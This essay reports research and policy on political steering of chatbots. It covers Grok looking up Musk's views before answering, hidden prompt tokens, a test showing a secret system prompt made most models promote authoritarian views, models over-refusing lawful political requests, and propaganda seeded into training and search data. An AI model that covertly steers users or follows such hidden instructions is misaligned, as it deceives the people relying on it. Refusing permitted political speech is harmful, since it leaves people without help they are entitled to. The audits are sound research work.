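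In the same week xAI released Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and on his first attempt it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked a similar question, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder reports the same pattern for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

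The system prompt did not mention Musk and instructed Grok to look for sources that represented all sides. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because it had information that xAI had made it, searched for what xAI or Musk had written in order to match the company's position. xAI changed the prompt to prevent this.

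If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's opinions can enter a model's answers without anyone deciding to put them there. The effect is more like a cultural prior than a command, except that it favours the views of one person, who can change what he posts from day to day. But outsiders can't check whether Grok's training encouraged this behaviour.

A test from October 2026 found a political lean that was harder to trace. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the developer interface and told the models not to hedge. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to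 answer the same question, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Parikh could get around this with simple prompts.

Parikh then repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats. Grok, which had preferred Republicans when it could search, made no choice in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. With search on, it had cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. Parikh concluded that Grok's lean came largely from its search queries and sources. A provider can therefore influence a model's political answers through search, as well as through training and the system prompt.

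It is not known whether xAI intervened there. Every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could not see or remove. These may have been routine technical instructions, or they may have affected which sources Grok used. A crude order to support Republicans seems unlikely, because Grok more often recommended the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. But the researchers could not rule out subtler instructions, even though xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

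### The American government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

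The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma. Its examples of such dogma in AI models include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The neutrality principle covers only judgements that somebody encoded on purpose, so a model that picked up a political bias from unbalanced training text could still comply. A deliberate bias could also comply if the vendor disclosed it, for instance by showing the system prompt. The order does not apply to models for the private market, allows exceptions for national security, and tells officials to avoid asking for a model's parameters where they can. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

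The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance in December 2025, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes the vendor made to comply with another country's rules. Federal buyers can therefore learn about instructions that are hidden from ordinary users. Agencies don't have to apply the guidance to models they get under a free open-source licence, and it expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

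Neither document prescribes an answer to any political question, and it is hard to point to an answer that changed because of them. Ball and Hackemann do cite reports that the Trump administration pressured technology companies to remove instructions about diversity. Such a change might also reach ordinary users, since separate versions cost money.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This defence has some force, because a government has ordinary reasons to want accurate tools for its staff, and someone worried about hidden steering should want a duty to disclose deliberate slant. But Trump's own remarks went beyond procurement. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he said Americans did not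 want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and encouraged all American companies to reject it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil-society groups worry that the policy gives officials too much power. In comments summarised by EPIC (2026), they argued that nobody had defined terms like "objectivity" and "historical accuracy", so an administration that ran its own tests could fail any model whose politics it disliked. Developers might then change their models to suit whoever was in office. Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and hardly examines existing contracts. These criticisms can both be right, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill can fear a vague rule even if they seldom check compliance.

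The first group of critics had some success. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, published a draft contract clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June draft drew more than 75 comments. The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective.

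The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend a model's use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The clause took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that contractors must disclose whether they changed a model at a foreign government's request. This duty would not cover a change requested by an American official.

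The American policy is much weaker than the Chinese one because a provider that fails a federal test loses the government as a customer, though a large one, but can still offer its model to the public.

### What providers have promised

Some providers have published limits on political steering. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The company reasons that people who seized power in the past needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that AI systems could remove this check if they obeyed every order. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone acquired it, whether courts or elections can still restrain it, and whether it depends on secrecy.

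OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more concerned with individual conversations. Under its 2025 versions, models should by default treat contested questions objectively and let users reach their own conclusions. They should not pursue an agenda of their own, which OpenAI says they could do through selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. Models that followed this perfectly would have little slant of the kind that matters here.

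But each company wrote its own document, trains its models on it and can revise it. A user who catches a model breaking the document's principles has no obvious way to enforce them. A consumer-protection agency might in principle treat a false public promise as deception, but it would first have to find out that the company had broken the promise.

A government can also punish a provider for keeping its limits. In early 2026 the American government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over whether the company had to allow their use for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) says the GSA's first draft clause followed this public break. The draft would have required AI systems to produce outputs for all lawful purposes, which could have overridden a provider's own restrictions. EPIC says the GSA later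 removed that provision. A provider's promise to keep its limits is therefore most useful against a government when the provider can afford to lose that government's business.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026), by researchers at Princeton, gives some idea of how political neutrality works in practice. In its audit of ChatGPT around the 2026 midterm elections, people in five states with close Senate races sent the same questions through their own accounts. Some of the questions named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom the participant should vote for. Before the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers. About a week afterwards, it did so in 34 of 616, and most of these answers favoured Democrats.

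ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. This change may be innocent, because the researchers had put the later questions in the past tense and people have less need for official voting information once an election is over. The answers were not more partisan overall, and the results are preliminary. Still, ChatGPT's caution about recommending candidates seems to have depended partly on the election calendar, and users would not have known this without an audit.

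### Which cases come to light

The known cases are a poor guide to how common hidden steering is. Users noticed the edit to Grok in May 2025 because the new answers were unrelated to their questions. If the same person had changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, and had made them sound measured, far fewer people would have had a reason to complain. The Chinese and American rules are known because governments announced them. If a provider quietly adjusted a few answers to please an official, users would see no strange answers and there would be no published rule.

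Censorship by chatbots is harder to count than older forms of censorship. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts on a social network, but only the user who asked the question sees a chatbot's refusal to answer.

Published prompts can help expose political steering, as they did in July 2025, but they don't show what a company did in training. An audit can find a political lean without finding its cause, as Convovo's did. Few subtle cases are known, which could be because providers rarely steer their models in secret or because they do it often and well enough to avoid detection.

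## Audits of the values that models express

In an audit, researchers put the same questions to several models and compare the answers, as Convovo did in its test of voting recommendations. Other auditors have measured models' moral values, their attitudes to authority and their willingness to criticise governments. Most of them wanted to know whether a model's answers depend on its developer's country, and their conclusions conflict. This disagreement matters for premise 2 because someone who controls a model gains little influence over its users if those users would have read much the same thing elsewhere.

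### How an audit works

Many auditors give models surveys that social scientists wrote for people, and accept only a number as an answer. Others let the model write freely and have people or a second model classify the text. Some ask how favourably a model views various world leaders. Counting refusals is simpler, since auditors only have to decide whether the model did what they asked.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which people rate actions such as divorce from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers, most of them at universities in Hong Kong, told each model that this was a global study of what people value in life and to respond only with a number. A model's answer can vary between attempts, so they asked each question 20 times and averaged the answers.

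Raw ratings are hard to compare, because some respondents give everything a high score. The researchers therefore adjusted each respondent's ratings to average zero, and then measured whether a model and a person had the same pattern of high and low ratings. Their measure was cosine similarity:

cos(m, h) = Σ mᵢhᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σhᵢ²)

Here mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's and the human's adjusted ratings of action i. The result is 1 if the two patterns match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

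Suppose a model rates homosexuality 9, divorce 8 and corporal punishment 1 (these numbers are invented). Subtracting its average of 6 gives adjusted ratings of 3, 2 and −5. One person's ratings of 7, 8 and 3 become 1, 2 and −3, which gives a similarity of 0.95 with the model. Another person's ratings of 3, 5 and 4 become −1, 1 and 0, which gives a similarity of −0.11. On these three questions, the model's pattern of ratings is much closer to the first person's.

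### American morals in Chinese models

The study compared ten Chinese and ten American models with about 5,200 Chinese and American people who had taken the World Values Survey. It also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, whether a model came from a Chinese or an American company made no detectable difference to the gap.

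Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, had slightly more effect. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to people from one country rose by about 0.04 when the researchers either asked in that country's language or told the model it had that nationality. It was less than 0.01 higher when the model's developer came from that country.

A few topics account for much of the models' lean toward American views. The models and the American participants gave care more weight than any other moral concern, while the Chinese participants gave it only average weight. Like the Americans, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and disapproved more strongly of corporal punishment. If anything, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

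The paper suggests some causes but doesn't test them. About half the text on the web is in English. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, which is close to care in the questionnaire's sense. And Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek did.

These results fit Cowen's claim that Chinese models have inherited American habits of mind, and they suggest that China's legal duty to uphold socialist values has had little effect on models' answers about private morality. But the Chinese government has shown much more interest in what models write about subversion and the nation's image. The study could not test answers on those topics, partly because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about security and political regimes. Five models also refused to rate some actions, such as abortion,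 in all 20 attempts, so the study left them out of its main comparison on that survey.

When a model refuses or evades survey questions, its values could falsely appear Western. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) put survey questions directly to three small models, two American and one Chinese. The answers placed all three near Western countries on a standard map of cultural values. But one of the American models refused as many as 30% of the questions, and 40% of the Chinese model's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

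The researchers then turned the survey questions into decisions and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The models' decisions were more secular and more favourable to self-expression than their survey answers, so evasive answers had not caused the lean. But the two methods do not measure quite the same thing. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both kinds of question, their survey answers reliably matched their decisions on only six of ten topics.

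### Authoritarian attitudes

Similar private morals don't guarantee similar politics, since someone can approve of divorce and still want a strong leader. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Russia, the European Union and the United States for right-wing authoritarianism. Psychologists use this term for a combination of submission to authority, support for harming people whom the authorities target, and strong commitment to traditional norms. It does not refer to party politics. The test includes the statement that the country needs a dose of law and order instead of more civil rights.

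Every model agreed with a substantial share of such statements, but expressed these attitudes much less often in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. There, about 1% to 8% of a model's texts put forward an authoritarian view without enough criticism of it. Grok 4.1 (American), EuroLLM (European) and GigaChat (Russian) stood out for high rates, and Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin does not predict how authoritarian its answers are. They based this conclusion on few models. Only two of the 17 were Chinese, and five of the nine American ones came from one model family, Olmo.

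Their conclusion conflicts with *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues. Einwiller and colleagues summarise that study as finding that models from authoritarian countries express more authoritarian opinions. They also discuss a study by Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), which used an early questionnaire about authoritarianism, ratings of world leaders and a task about role models, and found that models generally favour democratic values. Einwiller and colleagues object that psychologists have largely replaced the questionnaire, and that a model's associations with a politician may not carry over to the advice or policy statements it writes.

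A model's default attitudes may matter less than who runs it. When Einwiller and colleagues added a simple system prompt telling models to promote authoritarian views secretly, 15 of 17 became more authoritarian, and the effect was very large in realistic writing tasks. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Russian model YandexGPT 5. This is further evidence for premise 1, and a company could therefore pass an audit with its model's default settings and then deploy the model with very different ones.

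### Refusals on topics that governments care about

To isolate the effect of a topic, Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the place names. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. One of these models, Kimi, produced a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were in China and directed the user to official channels.

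The Chinese models also refused more often when the request was to organise other people than when it was only to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%, averaged over all three settings). They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. One would expect this if the models reproduced the priority that King and colleagues found among Chinese censors, and it gives premise 6 some support.

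However, the models applied that priority crudely and refused 42% of requests for criticism that involved no organising. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly identified about 95% as criticism that would not mobilise anyone.

The same pattern is weaker in American models. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

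*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, reports that models more often refuse to criticise governments that punish their critics. The board, which Meta funds, reviews Meta's decisions about online content. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, compared with 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

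The average hides large differences between models, as the rates for eight of them show.

| Model | Company | Refusals, places that permit criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
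| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Neither the company that made a model nor that company's country explains how often the model refused requests about repressive governments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of these requests while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than either DeepSeek model.

The models' explanations for their refusals don't clarify much. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the ground that it would not target any political figure, regardless of country. It then produced all five flyers the board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia.

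Some of this may be ordinary caution. The flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might be arrested. Consistent with this, most models refused flyers more often than poems. But such caution does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where people can criticise their leaders freely, and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The training text may contain so much about Beijing's claim to the island that the model treats anything about Taiwanese politics as sensitive, but this is speculation, and the Oversight Board says it could not determine the causes.

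The board also asked the models for opinions, and they refused 41% of the time whether or not the government punished its critics. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the repressive ones. They were less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against the repressive governments, often because of the danger to protesters. A citizen could therefore learn from a chatbot that her government abuses human rights and also that she should not protest, which might suit the government.

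The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST, the federal standards agency that includes CAISI, says that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS reports that this part of the evaluation used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and that the results were similar in English and Chinese.

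The direction of this result is believable, given what Liu and colleagues found, but its size is hard to interpret because a ratio of four could mean 80% against 20% or 4% against 1%. CAISI was also judging the products of its country's main rival in AI, and a comparable Chinese agency would presumably choose different narratives to test. CAISI (2026) later evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its main finding was that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading models.

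### Why the audits disagree

Liu and colleagues' results show how auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. The researchers first compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful nonpolitical ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But the comparison included only eight models, and when the researchers shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among them, about a quarter of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared without the two most permissive American models. Yet when the researchers changed only the place names, the Chinese models' refusal rate changed by 62 points.

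An auditor who averages over many political topics can therefore conclude that a model's origin hardly matters, even though origin has a large effect on answers about the topics that worry the home government. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* included no questions about protests or the Communist Party, so its results are compatible with Liu and colleagues'. The disagreement between Einwiller and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues is harder to settle, because both studies concern authoritarian opinions in general. *AuAu* tested only two Chinese models, which is too few to overturn the earlier finding.

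The form of the answer also matters. Einwiller and colleagues tested whether models that agreed with authoritarian statements on a numerical scale also wrote authoritarian texts in realistic tasks, and found almost no correlation (r = 0.01). When the models responded to the same statements in their own words, the correlation with the texts was 0.65. Both estimates are very imprecise because they come from only 14 models. The first could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.61, and the second from 0.02 to 0.91. Still, they are a reason for caution about *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, which relies entirely on numerical answers. A Chinese model might give corporal punishment the same rating as an American would but express different views in an essay about it.

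Free text has the drawback that somebody has to judge it. Einwiller and colleagues used three AI judges from different parts of the world and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. Compared with human annotators, this panel caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for these errors with the formula

p = (p̂ − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03),

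where p̂ is the share of answers that the judges flagged and p is the estimated true share. If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the estimate is 20%. Dividing by 0.35 also magnifies mistakes, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by almost three. Judges find refusals much easier. The Oversight Board's automatic classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

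Auditors often test models in a slightly different setup from the one the public uses. The Oversight Board accessed all the models it tested, including DeepSeek's, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It turned off those services' optional filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. DeepSeek's official app may well refuse more requests than the model the Board tested.

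For premise 2, these audits suggest that Chinese and American models have similar cultural priors but can differ sharply on topics that a government wants to control. The shared priors give no provider an advantage over its rivals, though they leave people with other values without an alternative. The sharp differences cover only a few topics, but those are the ones an authoritarian government needs to control. Even on those topics, switching from DeepSeek to a foreign model does not always help. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five of the board's requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping.

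The audits by Einwiller and colleagues and the Oversight Board used only English, so they could miss much of how models behave in other languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often when the topic was China, but evasive answers rose from 2% to 23% of the total. Some of these sent the user to official channels, and others hedged so much that they were of little use. An auditor who counted only refusals would have overestimated how freely the models answered in Chinese. Language can also change what an American model writes about China. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

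## How state-controlled media shape models the state does not run

In a test reported by ABC News, ChatGPT described China more favorably in Chinese than in English, although OpenAI has no obvious reason to want this difference. One explanation is that a model answering in Chinese draws mostly on Chinese text, much of which the Chinese government has shaped. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that government-shaped text has this effect in many countries, even when the government has no power over the company that trains the model.

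The direct way to test whether state media change a commercial model's answers would be to train the model twice, once with state media and once without, and compare the results. Outsiders can't do that, because companies keep their training data secret and training is too expensive. So the researchers ran six smaller studies, each meant to provide evidence the others lacked.

### Government scripts in the training data

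The researchers began with text they could trace to the Chinese government. Chinese newspapers print some articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body scripts, and an earlier study had identified 530,694 of these. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this state-coordinated media, meaning text that a government scripts or selects, whether or not it is labeled as such.

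In the first study, the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on. They counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. Even among pairs just above that threshold, one human reader thought 86% involved copying and another thought 95% did.

More than 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

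*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Good Authority, says that state-produced news is 41 times more common in training data than Chinese Wikipedia. But that ratio counts the news by matching text and Wikipedia by web address. When the researchers counted Wikipedia by matching text too, the ratio was about 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most were pages that shared stretches of official phrasing, rather than reprints. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Official language had spread across the Chinese web, and Common Crawl collected it from there.

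Companies might have removed this text before training their models. To check whether they had, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and counted how often a model produced a close copy of the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included official wording, but memorising a slogan need not change the opinions a model expresses.

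### What the scripts do to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding text that matched state media. They needed the last two sets for comparison because any Chinese text, or any Chinese news, might make a model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government.

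All versions then went through the same post-training in English. Each answered 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama model without the extra pretraining. The model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and government scripting adds to it.

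The original model answered that China is an autocracy. After further training on 64,000 documents, the version trained on web pages still gave that answer. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China is a hybrid system, not an autocracy, and the version trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy.

This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and the scripted news came near the end of Llama's. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words of other text. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely either version resembles the way companies train their models.

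The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares many of its characters. This suggested a test for commercial models. If state media had influenced them in the same way, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The fourth study put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to the government, leader or country concerned. They could not see which answer had originally been in Chinese. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

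The researchers then used models as judges to test more questions and more models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher rate. Correcting these results with human judgements of a sample barely changed them.

These percentages don't measure how much more favorable to the government one answer was than the other. Both answers in a pair could be critical, with the Chinese one only slightly milder.

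When prompted in Chinese, several models were more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well as China, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The favourable view of China may have a more innocent explanation, which is that people who write in Chinese simply think better of the country. Friendly coverage in Chinese state media might explain the milder view of North Korea's government, which ordinary patriotism doesn't easily explain. But the study can't separate the effect of scripted articles from that of censorship, which removes criticism from the web before anyone can collect it.

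Researchers' questions may not resemble what people really ask, so the fifth study used 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and still found the gap. In a sample of political conversations in Chinese, half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. A slanted answer can therefore also reach people who never use a chatbot but read what it wrote.

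### The pattern in 37 countries

If state media cause the gap, it should also appear in other countries where the government controls the press. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. A country's own media probably supply much of the text in such a language. The researchers asked about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the press-freedom index of the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

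The less free a country's press, the more often models gave a more favourable answer in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, some models were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. The design also leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Arabic, so it can't show what happens when several governments' media compete in one language.

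Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and they rest their case on how well the six studies fit together. They also concede that they could identify only part of the material the Chinese state influences, and that they never observed a commercial model trained without such material. Their case is strong on the direction of the effect but much weaker on its size, because only the Llama experiment changed the training text, and it did so unrealistically.

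The paper's audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced. On the project's website, *Model Audit* repeats the language comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. The repeat left out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed almost a quarter of Gemini's questions. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists.

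Newer models memorised more of the state's phrases than older ones, according to *Memorization Evidence*. But the researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text and let them write longer answers, which could account for some of the increase.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had an unusually small gap between languages because its English answers already favoured the Chinese government. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and DeepSeek's model was the most favourable to China in both languages. In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. A government still gains far more influence over a model's answers by being able to regulate its provider than by having its media in the training data.

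### Seeding on purpose

The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and the researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models in the period they studied. Russia may be an exception. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024.

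The network's sites are so awkward to use that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected they were not meant for people. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories so that language models repeat them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His boast shows that the idea was circulating, but it does not prove that the network was built for this purpose. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the project claim only a "potential intent".

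Seeded text can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers may collect it for training, as they collected China's scripts, or the chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question. The second route needs no training and can work on the day the page appears. Most tests of Russian seeding use chatbots that search the web, or examine the sources chatbots cite, so they provide little evidence about how seeding affects models through training.

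Estimates of how often the seeding succeeds vary greatly. Sadeghi and Blachez made the first one, for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed it in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025). Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a test by the British think tank Demos that used articles from a different source, a fake human-rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The most recent estimate is in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026).

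| Source | Models | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 15 false stories that the Pravda network spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 prompts, from well-known false claims to obscure ones | 5% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 5 | 50 claims from the fake human-rights group | 17% |
| GDI | 2 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

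The choice of questions explains much of this variation. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, that it used obscure ones designed to get around safeguards, and that it did not distinguish between responses that repeated a claim and those that flagged it as disinformation. Their own prompts included five of NewsGuard's, three about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five about details found only in Pravda stories. From Manchester and Bern, they entered these prompts repeatedly into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok.

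Of their 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, almost all in response to the narrow prompts, and only four of those used the citation to support a false claim. The researchers conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. GDI's result fits this explanation. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, so its 70% figure measures how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large respond when a user asks about one, not how often users do.

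Data voids and deliberate seeding can also work together. When a propagandist invents a story, no reputable newspaper has covered the event, so his own websites fill the void. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes invented stories spreading this way. Alyukov and colleagues' results are good evidence that the network had not changed chatbots' answers about Ukraine in general, but they don't show that seeding fails on the obscure subjects where it would be easiest.

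A test by the broadcaster NDR also suggests a modest effect on ordinary users. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the Pravda network in response to only two of NDR's 30 queries, although the network's German edition published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

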